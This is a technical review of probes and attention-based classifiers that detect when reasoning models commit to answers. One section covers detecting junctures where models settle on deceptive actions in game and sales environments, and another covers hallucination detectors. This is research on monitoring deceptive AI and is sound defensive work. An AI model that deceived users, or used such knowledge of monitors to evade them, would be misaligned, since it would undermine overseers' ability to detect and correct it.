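The probe predicts whether the model currently has no guess, a temporary guess or a final one, but not what the answer is. Scalena and colleagues trained it on competition-style mathematics problems and counted a commitment as detected after two "final" predictions in a row. They report detection rates of 92% for GPT-OSS-20B, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for Gemma 4 on new problems of the same kind. The rates ranged from 69% to 99% on other kinds of tasks.

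The detection rates seem to include late firings, although the paper defines detection as firing within two sentences of the commitment boundary. In the appendix, the rates for detection and early firing add up to 100%. But for Qwen3-14B, the median delay was 19% of the trace, and the probe fired exactly at the boundary in only 4% of traces.

Scalena and colleagues varied the layer, the window and the way of summarising tokens, but they did not test the probe without its pooled part, so their tests also do not show how much the pooling helped. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens in the window was always worse than using only the last one, and they conclude that the most recent token carries most of the information about the boundary. For two of the three models, the probe fired early less often with a window of 64 tokens than with larger windows. A probe may therefore be able to detect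 whether a model has settled on an answer from tokens near the current one, even when it cannot detect the answer itself from them.

### Results on DeepSeek-R1

Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe for each layer of DeepSeek-R1 on a harder task, predicting which of four options the model would finally choose on MMLU-Redux. They tested each probe on 528 other questions. According to their own summary, they averaged the accuracy over all token positions in each question, then over questions. The table shows the best layer for each probe.

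| Probe | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | MMLU-Redux | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on a single token | MMLU-Redux | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | MMLU-Redux | 28.24% |
| Attention probe trained on MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond | 67.77% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The 87.98% is an average over the whole reasoning trace, so it doesn't measure accuracy at the start. A probe that scored 76% throughout the first half of every trace and 100% throughout the second would have about the same average.

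The probes nevertheless predicted many answers very early. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in option B as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed level. On a question about Python, the probe favoured B until step 38, when the model identified a difference between two versions of the language. The written reasoning and the probe's prediction then both changed.

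In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces contained about half as many reconsiderations and similar turns per step as the rest (0.020 compared with 0.045). Boppana and colleagues infer that such turns mark genuine uncertainty, though easy questions would also make the probe confident and these turns less frequent.

On GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy rose gradually, much like the accuracy of the forced answers. To quantify the contrast with MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues compared the slope of the probe's accuracy curve with that of the second language model, which guessed the answer from the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast. The measure partly reflects where the curves begin, since a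 probe that is already accurate at the start has little room to improve.

The transfer to GPQA-Diamond suggests that the probe learned more than the vocabulary of its training questions. Fine-tuning it on about 20 GPQA questions raised its accuracy only from 67.77% to 67.78%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds almost nothing, but they used a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, a probe trained from scratch on MMLU-Redux did not beat chance after 20 passes through the data, so a few questions could hardly have changed the weights.

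Whether the method appeared to work depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, accuracy ranged from 74.94% to 87.98%, depending on the penalty on large weights. At 0.0001 it ranged from 76.19% to 79.48%, and at 0.00001 it was about 25.5% at every penalty. A researcher who tried only the lowest rate might have concluded that the answer was not in the hidden states. Probes also failed at most layers of the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training was the cause.

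Many such failures show up in the training loss. Guessing evenly among four options gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, so a probe whose loss is still near that value has learned nothing even about its own training data. When Han and colleagues trained attention probes to predict the next candidate in their puzzles, the final loss was between 1.80 and 1.91, no better than the roughly 1.79 expected from guessing. They did not go on to compute accuracies. Training the same probe from several random starting points also helps, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of three such runs.

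### How fair was the linear probe?

Boppana and colleagues trained the linear probe with the settings that had worked best for the attention probe, but the best learning rate for one may not suit the other. The linear probe also appears to have used the same direction at every position in the trace. Even near the end, where the text usually makes the answer clear, the linear probe did only slightly better than chance.

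That pattern suggests a weak probe as well as missing information. When Cox and colleagues trained a separate direction for one fixed position, the colon before the reasoning, they predicted smaller models' answers almost perfectly on two of four tasks. So the 31.85% shows only that a single direction with these settings does not recover DeepSeek-R1's answer at arbitrary positions. A probe trained only on the last token of the prompt might still recover it.

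The attention probe's headline accuracy may also be slightly inflated, because it comes from the setting and layer that scored best on the test set. With 528 questions, this could add a point or two, which is negligible next to a gap of 56 points.

### The missing mean-pooling baseline

The comparison also lacks a probe with mean pooling, so it can't show whether the gap comes from the attention probe's access to every token in the prefix or from its learned weights over those tokens. Other studies have separated the two, and learned weights often added little.

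In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The last-token probe consistently performed poorly. The attention probe was the best on the development data, but only slightly better than mean pooling. A probe that weights each token by its own score did slightly better on the test data, and mean pooling did best with few training examples.

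McKenzie and colleagues suggest that pooling helps because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. They also show how learned weights can fail. In one prompt, "jammer" had a high value, which pointed to high stakes, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes". Those words had low values, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

EleutherAI compared probes on two collections of classification tasks, using two small Gemma models. On the first collection, mean pooling generally beat the last token. An attention probe with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, while one with a single head had mixed results. On the second collection, the last-token probe generally beat mean pooling, and even the eight-head attention probe had no clear advantage over it. An attention probe with an extreme position term is a last-token probe, so the lack of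 a clear advantage must come from training or from generalisation to new examples.

The optimiser, which adjusts the probe's parameters, also affected the ranking. EleutherAI trained its attention probes with AdamW and its standard mean and last-token probes with LBFGS. The eight-head probe beat mean pooling in every case when both used AdamW, but only in most cases when mean pooling used LBFGS. Training every probe with AdamW for fairness would have overstated the benefit of attention.

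Learned pooling can also reduce performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes hidden states by their distances from a set of reference points. In this setting, a single-head attention probe was consistently worse than mean pooling with matched features. On one dataset, the gap was much larger for long responses than for short ones. On ordinary hidden states, the two methods performed similarly.

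This can happen because concentrated weights, which help when a few tokens carry the signal, waste evidence when many do. In the earlier example of a weak signal spread evenly over sixteen positions, mean pooling does as well as the sum, with an AUROC of 0.92. A probe that has learned to put equal weight on only four of the positions reaches 0.76.

The last token sometimes gives better results than pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and maximum pooling worked best for the other two. Pooled probes in such a comparison need to be trained separately. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that maximum pooling reduced performance, but it applied a direction fitted at the last token to every token. The paper concludes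 only that this direction does not transfer, not that a direction fitted across tokens would do worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues show how a comparison can mislead without a pooled baseline. They compared ordinary probes with probes trained on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the autoencoder probes pooled over all tokens, they won on 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when both kinds pooled, so much of the autoencoders' apparent benefit had come from access to more tokens.

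The same could be true of DeepSeek-R1, but these studies don't show whether it is. They mostly concern properties of a text, such as its topic or the harm involved, and a model may represent an answer it has yet to give differently. Measuring how much of the 56 points came from the learned attention weights would require a mean-pooled probe on the same hidden states, with its own learning-rate search.

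### Does the probe find a decision or make one?

Even if learned weights are necessary, the attention probe could still be predicting the answer from evidence that the model has not yet combined. Boppana and colleagues reject this because the probe trained on random labels stayed near chance, which they take to show that the real probe reads out information without extra computation. But the control cannot rule out extra computation, because any probe scores at chance on random labels for new questions, however much computation it can do.

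Suppose a model reads four options and, at the last token of each, encodes the option's letter and how plausible the option seems. The plausibilities for A to D are 1, 4, 0 and 1, all encoded along the same direction. The model has not compared the options, so none of its hidden states encodes which one is best.

An attention probe can make the comparison. Its query picks out the plausibility direction, so the scores of the four tokens are 1, 4, 0 and 1, and all other tokens get very low scores. The softmax then gives the four tokens weights of about 0.04, 0.89, 0.02 and 0.04. If each token's value is its letter, the pooled output is B.

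The other probes behave much as they did on DeepSeek-R1. A linear probe at a later token performs at chance because the activations there don't encode the comparison. An attention probe trained on random labels also performs at chance. Mean pooling fails because it yields the average plausibility and one copy of each letter, regardless of which option is most plausible. So even a large advantage over mean pooling would not prove that the attention probe had found a stored decision. Attention weights concentrated on a single token would not prove it either, because the probe makes the comparison itself when it selects that token.

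Some of Boppana and colleagues' results fit this account. Their best probes for DeepSeek-R1 were already well above chance while the model was still processing the question, before it began reasoning. The prefixes given to the probes evidently include the prompt, and therefore the tokens of the options. But these results fit an early decision just as well, because a model could compare the options as soon as it has read the last one.

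Other evidence rules out the simpler explanation that the probe works out the correct answer by itself. Han and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Qwen3-8B and examined 102 exam questions that the model got wrong. The probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. It also wasn't just repeating the text, since before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, its accuracy was already 40 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common letter. On questions where they could measure accuracy both before and after the first mention of the final answer, it was 73.1% before and 90.0% after.

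These results show that the probe predicts the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. But if the model had misjudged how plausible the options were, a probe that compared those judgments would produce the same wrong answer. The results therefore don't show whether the probe reads a commitment the model has already made or works out the answer by comparing the model's judgments.

Forced answering does not distinguish between them. Early in the MMLU-Redux traces, when the probe and DeepSeek-R1's forced answer disagreed, the forced answer matched the model's eventual choice more often than the probe did. The difference shrank as the reasoning went on. So the model could have produced the answers the probe predicted. With GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did better on MMLU-Redux, and the forced answer did better on GPQA-Diamond. But as Boppana and colleagues note, the text that forces an answer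 gives the model several more tokens of computation. The model could be comparing the options for the first time during those tokens.

The distinction matters more for locating the commitment than for predicting behaviour. If the evaluations in the prompt nearly determine the answer, resampled continuations will give the same answer, and the model has committed in the behavioural sense. Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop DeepSeek-R1 early, which saved 67.7% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. Both results are possible even if no hidden state stores the chosen letter.

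Probes can also read partial results while the model's answer is still unstable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of a model on arithmetic. Linear probes recovered the carried digits about equally well in both, but the answer each version gave when asked directly changed substantially during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking any early probe result against which answer the model itself prefers, whether that preference persists at later points, and the results of causal interventions.

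### Tests that would separate the two

The most direct way to test whether the model or the probe compares the options is to retrain the probe on only the tokens between the end of the last option and the current position. If the model has compared the options and stored the result, some of those tokens should encode it. If accuracy drops sharply without the option tokens, the probe was probably doing the comparison, although the model might have stored its decision at the last token of option D. A separate linear probe trained on only that token's hidden state would check for this, because it could not read all four evaluations from their original tokens.

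Han and colleagues used an attention probe restricted to 64 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it predicted the final answer letter 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. By the end, it reached 91.5%. The early signal may be in the prompt, outside the probe's window. But Boppana and colleagues' full-prefix probe averaged only 64.46% on the same distilled model, compared with 87.98% on the full-size one, so there may have been less early signal to find. Comparing the 64-token window with the full prefix on one model would settle this.

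Another test uses pairs of traces that start from the same question and end in different answers. Their hidden states are identical at the end of the prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. At each point before the text names an answer, the researcher measures how often the probe gives the higher probability of answer B to the trace that ends in B. If the probe succeeds, it must be using something that arose during the reasoning. That could still be a revised evaluation of one option rather than a decision, so the researcher also needs to resample continuations from these points. If the probe separates two traces whose continuations still lead to several different answers, it has detected a tendency before the model has committed.

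## Use the model's own attention patterns as evidence

An attention-pooled probe learns how much weight to give each token position. The model's own attention heads also weight positions, since each head distributes its attention over the text so far at every token. Researchers can compute statistics from these attention patterns and use them as features for a classifier.

If a model stored its decision at token 40, later tokens may start to attend to token 40, and the attention weights would show this even if a probe on the later tokens' hidden states found nothing. Comparing attention patterns at the ends of successive sentences also shows when attention moves. However, attention features can't show what information the model took from the tokens it attended to.

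### Grounding, concentration and transition

Merrill and Srivastava based their attention features on a trace from Bluff, the card game among their five environments. In the sentence before a juncture, the model was still weighing tactics. The next sentence began "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is", and the rate of deceptive continuations rose sharply. The final token of that sentence attended more to recent text, especially the preceding sentence, than the preceding sentence's own final token had. Other Bluff traces tended to show a similar shift towards local text.

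They therefore compute features from the attention row of the last token of each sentence. Let C be the tokens of the current sentence, H all the tokens before it, and P a nearby part of H, such as the preceding sentence. With a(j) as the weight on token j, the total and per-token attention to a set of tokens S are

A(S) = Σ a(j) over j in S

Ā(S) = A(S) / (number of tokens in S)

and the grounding of one region X relative to another region Y is

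G(X, Y) = Ā(X) / (Ā(X) + Ā(Y))

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The concentration features use the weights on earlier tokens, rescaled to sum to one: p(j) = a(j) / A(H).

| Family | Feature | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Local grounding | G(C, P) |
| Grounding | History grounding | G(C, H) |
| Grounding | Recency bias | G(P, rest of H) |
| Grounding | Previous-sentence share | A(P) / A(H) |
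| Concentration | Entropy | −Σ p(j) log p(j) |
| Concentration | Top-1 and top-5 mass | Largest p(j), and sum of the five largest |
| Concentration | Herfindahl index | Σ p(j)² |
| Concentration | Effective support | 1 / Σ p(j)² |
| Transition | Delta | f(t) − f(t−1) |
| Transition | Slope | Slope of f over the last three sentences |
| Transition | Running deviation | f(t) − mean of all earlier values |
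| Transition | Min gap and max gap | f(t) − smallest earlier value, and f(t) − largest earlier value |

Another concentration feature is the entropy of the whole row, including the current sentence. In the transition formulas, f(t) is any of the other features at the end of sentence t. Merrill and Srivastava summarise the values from all heads and layers by their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, so the classifier's input doesn't show which head a value came from.

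### Two boundaries in one head

Suppose a text has four sentences of two tokens each. One head has the following weights at the ends of sentences 3 and 4.

| Token (sentence) | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 4 (2) | 5 (3) | 6 (3) | 7 (4) | 8 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| End of sentence 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

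At the end of sentence 4, the per-token attention is 0.20 for the current sentence, 0.18 for the preceding sentence and 0.10 for all six earlier tokens. History grounding is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or 0.67.

| Feature | End of sentence 3 | End of sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Local grounding | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| History grounding | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recency bias | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Previous-sentence share | 0.25 | 0.60 |
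| Entropy | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| Top-1 mass | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Effective support | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Attention has moved from the start of the text to the current and preceding sentences. Three of the grounding features rise steeply, but local grounding hardly changes because attention to both sentences rose together.

Most of the increase in entropy comes from the longer text rather than from more diffuse attention. The maximum entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, with four earlier tokens, and ln 6, or 1.79, with six. Both rows are at about 88% of their maximum.

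If history grounding was 0.40 at the end of sentence 2, then at sentence 4 its delta is 0.33, slope 0.13, running deviation 0.30, min gap 0.33 and max gap 0.27.

### Heads that attend to the first token

Many heads put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text's content, a pattern known as an attention sink. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sorted heads by the type of position they attend to most, relative to uniform attention. In Pythia 410M and in models with about a billion active parameters, at least 70% of heads fell into the first-token class. The threshold was 30 times the uniform weight, or about 12% of a head's attention in a 256-token text, so a head in this class may still direct most of its attention elsewhere.

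Such heads can obscure the shifts that attention features are meant to detect. Suppose a second head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and splits the other 10% among the remaining tokens in the same proportions as in the example. Its history grounding rises only from 0.065 to 0.125, compared with 0.33 to 0.67 for the first head, and its top-1 mass hardly changes, from 0.93 to 0.94. Local grounding is unaffected, because neither the current nor the preceding sentence contains the first token. If 70% of heads behaved like the second head and 30% like the first, history grounding would rise by 0.14 on average.

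One remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the other weights:

a′(j) = a(j) / (1 − a(1))

This gives exactly the softmax over the remaining tokens. But it also makes a head with 3% of its attention on those tokens look as prominent as one with 90%, although they may contribute very little to the first head's output.

Dropping the first token may also discard useful information. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested two sets of attention features for detecting answers that the source text does not support. One set recorded the highest total attention that any token received in each head. It outperformed the other set, which had seven simpler statistics, in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, but it also had 64 inputs instead of seven and covered more heads.

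Merrill and Srivastava define H as all tokens before the current sentence, including the first token. The simplest check would be to compute every feature with and without that token.

Xu also warns that classifying heads by their strongest pattern misses some relevant ones, because a head can attend mainly to the first token and still have a second function. He therefore measures the pattern of interest in all heads, whatever their main class.

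### Prediction in an unseen environment

For each of four reasoning models, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four environments to predict which sentence boundaries were deceptive commitment junctures, then tested them on the fifth, holding out each environment in turn. The last-token baseline used the final layer's hidden state, either in full or reduced with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation. A word-based baseline used the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The table gives the average AUROC over the held-out environments, with standard errors for the main comparison.

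| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill Llama-8B | R1-Distill Qwen-7B | R1-Distill Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Final-token activations | 0.645 ± 0.014 | 0.705 ± 0.022 | 0.714 ± 0.016 | 0.653 ± 0.014 |
| Compressed activations | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| All attention features | 0.673 ± 0.024 | 0.641 ± 0.014 | 0.729 ± 0.009 | 0.707 ± 0.012 |
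| Grounding only | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Concentration only | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Attention + compressed activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

Attention features outperformed the full activations on three models and lost on R1-Distill Llama-8B. If the errors are independent, the only clear win was on R1-Distill Qwen-14B, by 2.9 standard errors. The other two wins were by 1.0 and 0.8 standard errors, and the loss was by 2.5. Averaged over the four models, attention features were ahead by 0.008.

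The combined classifier provides better evidence, because adding attention features to the compressed activations raised the AUROC on every model, by 0.080, 0.018, 0.060 and 0.071. The attention features evidently contain information that the classifier did not get from the compressed final-layer state. The combination did better than the full activations on three models and slightly worse on the Llama model.

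Training on only one environment also reduced AUROC less for the attention features than for the full activations. AUROC fell by an average of 0.062 for the full activations, to between 0.584 and 0.644, and by 0.035 for the attention features, to between 0.618 and 0.688. The attention features' average advantage grew from 0.008 to 0.035, though they still scored lower on the Llama model.

For honest junctures, where the rate of deception falls sharply, the paper's text is inconsistent with its table. According to the text, attention scored higher than the full activations on all four models. In the table, attention scored higher on GPT-OSS-20B (0.711 against 0.601) and R1-Distill Qwen-14B (0.705 against 0.643), about the same on the Llama model (0.660 against 0.662), and lower on R1-Distill Qwen-7B (0.666 against 0.683).

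The word-based baseline never exceeded 0.544 for deceptive junctures. It depends on vocabulary that the environments share, and they share little. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B's traces, for example, the sentences at junctures contain words such as "commission" in Investment Advisor and "conceal" in Car Sales. Word counts fail even though human readers could recognise many of the junctures from the text. A language model that reads the same prefix would be a much stronger text baseline.

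### Decisions, positions and sentence lengths

Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the classifier learns to detect when attention departs from its earlier values. Their main evidence is feature importance, a measure of how much each input contributes to the classifier's decisions. In the single-environment setting, transition features accounted for 71.9% of total importance in GPT-OSS-20B, 85.5% in R1-Distill Llama-8B and 84.3% in R1-Distill Qwen-7B.

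But transition features also outnumber the others. If each grounding and concentration feature has all five kinds of transition feature listed (counting min gap and max gap separately), transitions make up five sixths of the inputs and would account for 83% of the importance even if every feature contributed equally.

Removing feature families is a better test. In the main experiment, grounding features without transitions scored 0.672, 0.648, 0.721 and 0.693, while grounding transitions alone scored 0.674, 0.638, 0.720 and 0.715. Transitions did noticeably better only on R1-Distill Qwen-14B. Both sets clearly beat concentration features, so where the model attends matters more than how narrowly it focuses its attention.

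The features can also reveal where a sentence is in the trace. If a feature varies randomly around a constant mean with standard deviation σ, the smallest of 10 earlier values is on average 1.5σ below the mean, and the smallest of 50 is 2.25σ below. The min gap therefore grows as the text gets longer, even if nothing changes in the model. Min gap and max gap features were among the most important in the main experiment. Deceptive junctures tend to come in the second half of a trace, so this effect alone could improve a classifier's performance.

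Sentence length matters in a similar way. If a head always puts 60% of its attention on the last two tokens, its per-token attention to the current sentence is at least 0.15 when the sentence has four tokens, but can be as low as 0.03 when it has 20. If per-token attention to the preceding sentence is 0.01, these minimums give a local grounding of 0.94 and 0.75.

Hidden states can also encode position and length, so neither effect necessarily favours attention. But the comparison needs a baseline that uses only the sentence number and the lengths of the current and preceding sentences, and Merrill and Srivastava do not report one.

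A classifier that detects junctures may also fail to distinguish deceptive from honest ones. When the model sums up the options and settles on one, the sentence probably refers back to the preceding text whichever option the model chooses. The direct test is to train a classifier on junctures alone to predict whether each is deceptive or honest. If accuracy then fell to chance with attention features but not with activations, attention would show only that the model is deciding, and its choice could be read from the hidden state.

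### Was the last-token baseline too weak?

The attention features used every layer, while the activation baseline used only the last. This imbalance alone could explain an average advantage of 0.008.

Research on hallucination suggests that the choice of layer matters. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained probes at five depths and found relevant information throughout the network. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) built its detector from the entire residual stream, which sets a precedent for giving a last-token baseline all layers.

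The classifier may also have put the activations at a disadvantage. Merrill and Srivastava used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each splitting on one input at a time. This suits an entropy or grounding ratio, which is meaningful as a single number, but a direction in a hidden state may be spread over thousands of numbers. Suppose two classes differ by two standard deviations along a direction that draws equally on 4,096 coordinates, with independent noise in each. A linear probe that finds this direction has an AUROC of 0.92. On any one coordinate, the classes differ by only 2/√4,096, or about 0.03, standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51, so a tree would need a great many splits to recover the signal.

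PCA could help by turning such a direction into a single input, but it keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that separate the classes. Compression slightly reduced AUROC on three of the four models. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that the signal is in sparse or extreme directions. Their appendix describes the activation features as a test of whether junctures are linearly recoverable, but no classifier in the comparison is linear.

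### Lookback Lens and its successors

An earlier study compared attention ratios with hidden states using the same linear classifier for both. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to detect contextual hallucinations, in which a model has the right facts in its prompt but writes something that they do not support. For each head, they computed

lookback ratio = Ā(context) / (Ā(context) + Ā(new text))

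This is the grounding formula with the prompt as one region and the model's own response as the other. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. A logistic regression uses the ratios, averaged over a span of text, to predict whether the span is factual. GPT-4o labelled the spans, and its labels agreed with human judgments 97% of the time in a sample of 70 summaries.

The classifier was trained on either question answering or summarisation and tested on both. In one setting the boundaries of the hallucinated spans were known, and in the other the classifier judged windows of eight tokens, as it would have to during generation. The table compares the ratios with the hidden state at layer 28 of 32.

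| Setting | Trained on questions: hidden state | Trained on questions: lookback ratios | Trained on summaries: hidden state | Trained on summaries: lookback ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spans, same task | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.833 | 0.888 |
| Known spans, other task | 0.836 | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.820 |
| Windows, same task | 0.973 | 0.871 | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Windows, other task | 0.577 | 0.661 | 0.588 | 0.660 |

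With known spans, neither attention ratios nor hidden states are consistently better. With windows, hidden states score about 0.10 higher than attention ratios on the training task and 0.07 to 0.08 lower on the other task. So the attention ratios generalised better in the harder setting, but they did not detect more when the training and test data were alike.

Hidden states score suspiciously high on windows from the training task. A window can mix factual and hallucinated text, so windows should be harder to classify than known spans, yet the AUROC rises from 0.914 on spans to 0.973 on windows. This would happen if windows from the same response appeared in both training and test data, because the probe could then recognise the response.

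The layer comparison is directly relevant to Merrill and Srivastava's baseline. With known spans from the other task, moving from the final layer to layer 28 raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.836 and from 0.818 to 0.847. These gains are larger than attention's average advantage in the deception experiment. Chuang and colleagues report that using several or all layers was not significantly better than using layer 28 alone, so one well-chosen layer might be enough.

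Later detectors use other statistics of the attention pattern. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) treats the pattern as a graph and gives a linear probe entropy and measures of how tokens pass on attention. The probe outperformed one based on the graph's eigenvalues, but both methods use attention, so the result does not show whether attention adds anything to hidden states. *LEMON* (2026) learns from attention maps to monitor language models absent from its training data. It also clarifies that the pattern that produces a response token belongs to the query at the preceding position, which is easy to get wrong when computing lookback ratios.

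Volodichev and colleagues tested whether attention adds to hidden states. They had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters read a source text and another model's answer, and trained logistic regressions to predict whether the text supported the answer. Adding attention features to hidden states significantly improved the F1 score in four of 12 combinations of dataset and model. On one dataset, it raised the largest model's score from 0.742 to 0.791. In two other combinations, attention features significantly improved the score only when added to statistics about the next-token probabilities. They never significantly reduced it.

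A linear classifier can therefore benefit from attention features. But the comparison is still uneven across layers, because the hidden states came from one middle layer while the attention features that gave the highest score came from every head. The labels also record whether a text supports a finished answer, not whether a model has settled on a future action.

Memory used to be an obstacle, because a full attention matrix for one 32-head layer takes up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000. Volodichev and colleagues compute the statistics without storing the matrix. The share of attention on the prompt, for example, needs only one running sum per row, updated as the model processes the keys. Extracting the statistics used by five published detectors from every head of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

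### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The traces and juncture labels that Merrill and Srivastava collected would allow a fairer test. It would compare six sets of inputs:

1. sentence number and sentence lengths
2. the last token's hidden states at all layers
3. the same hidden states plus those at the ends of earlier sentences
4. attention features from all heads and layers
5. sets 2 and 4 together
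6. sets 3 and 4 together

Both a penalised logistic regression and XGBoost would be trained on each set, with the same number of hyperparameter settings tried for each. All choices, including how to compress the hidden states, would be made by cross-validation, holding out one of the four training environments at a time. A layer-by-layer version should pair each head's attention pattern with the hidden state from the layer below, because the head computes its query from that state.

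If adding attention to a probe that already has the last token's states from all layers doesn't improve it, the weak baseline explains the published advantage. If attention does improve the probe, but the gain disappears once the probe also has the states at earlier sentence ends, the missing information was at those positions. Any gain that remains could come from tokens within the earlier sentences or from the match between positions. An attention score is a product of two hidden states, which a linear classifier can't compute even when it has both.

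Five environments are too few to detect small differences. If the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.04 across environments, the mean gap over five environments has a standard error of 0.018 and must exceed about 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level. With 18 environments, a mean gap of 0.02 would be significant.

### Is attention an explanation?

Even if attention features do better in this comparison, they may only correlate with the commitment. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a long dispute about what attention weights explain. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention distributions could lead to identical predictions. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector v, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the output v, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Serrano and Smith found that same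 year that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect on a model's output, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes had a large one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter responded, also in 2019, by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model uses. An attention pattern can be plausible without being faithful. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but only interventions can establish which patterns drive a model's behaviour.

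A detector needs neither property, because it only has to predict correctly on new data. The dispute matters when researchers use attention to say how or where a model commits. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that commitment is "implemented as a local grounding event", meaning that the model ties its decision to the reasoning it has just written. This is plausible, but a model writing a sentence that begins "Putting it all together" would attend to the preceding text whether or not it was committing to an answer.

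In *Lookback Lens*, more attention to the source text predicted fewer hallucinations in some attention heads, as one would expect, but more in others. A classifier restricted to the 100 heads where attention to the source most strongly predicted fewer hallucinations had an AUROC of 0.754 when transferred from questions to summaries, compared with 0.828 for one using the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign.

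Chuang and colleagues also used their classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations at a time, which raised the share of correct summaries on a new dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. The score is therefore useful for ranking text, but this result does not show that the attention ratios cause hallucinations, because the procedure selects text without changing where the model attends.

A direct test of the grounding account would change the attention weights themselves. At a juncture, a researcher could reduce the weight on the preceding sentence, rescale the other weights, leave the value vectors unchanged and resample the continuations. Merrill and Srivastava's patching experiments instead replace the activations of selected heads, so they test whether those heads matter but not whether the shift in attention matters.

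## Test for signals spread over many positions, heads or layers

A model may spread a commitment over several locations. For example, twenty tokens might each carry weak evidence of the answer, or two tokens might each store one side of a comparison. A probe on any single token does badly in both cases. Adding up the evidence across tokens recovers the answer in the first case but not the second, so a researcher needs a different probe for each.

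### Signals that add up

Suppose the "yes" and "no" texts differ by 0.5 standard deviations at each of 20 positions, with independent noise. If two normal distributions have means d standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One position gives Φ(0.35), or 0.64. Summing all 20 multiplies the difference between the classes by 20 but the noise only by √20:

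d = 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24

AUROC = Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94

Mean pooling can reach this figure if every position encodes the answer along the same direction. If the directions differ, the probe needs separate weights for each position, which makes 81,920 weights for 20 positions with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A less demanding method is to train one probe per position and fit a second linear classifier to their 20 scores. The second classifier should be trained on questions that were not used to train the probes, because otherwise it will give too much weight to the probes that overfitted most.

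The 0.94 figure depends on the noise being independent, which is unlikely within one text, where all the tokens attend to the same earlier words. If the noise at every pair of positions has a correlation of 0.2, the sum reaches only 0.76, and adding more positions would not raise it above 0.79. A joint probe can also overfit more easily because it has more inputs, so it needs a control that uses the same number of positions from before the question.

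### Signals that exist only in combination

Suppose position A stores whether a claim is true (a = +1 if true, −1 if false) and position B stores whether the question negates it (b = −1 if it does, +1 if not). The answer is "yes" when a × b = +1. All four combinations are equally common, and no other token depends on a or b.

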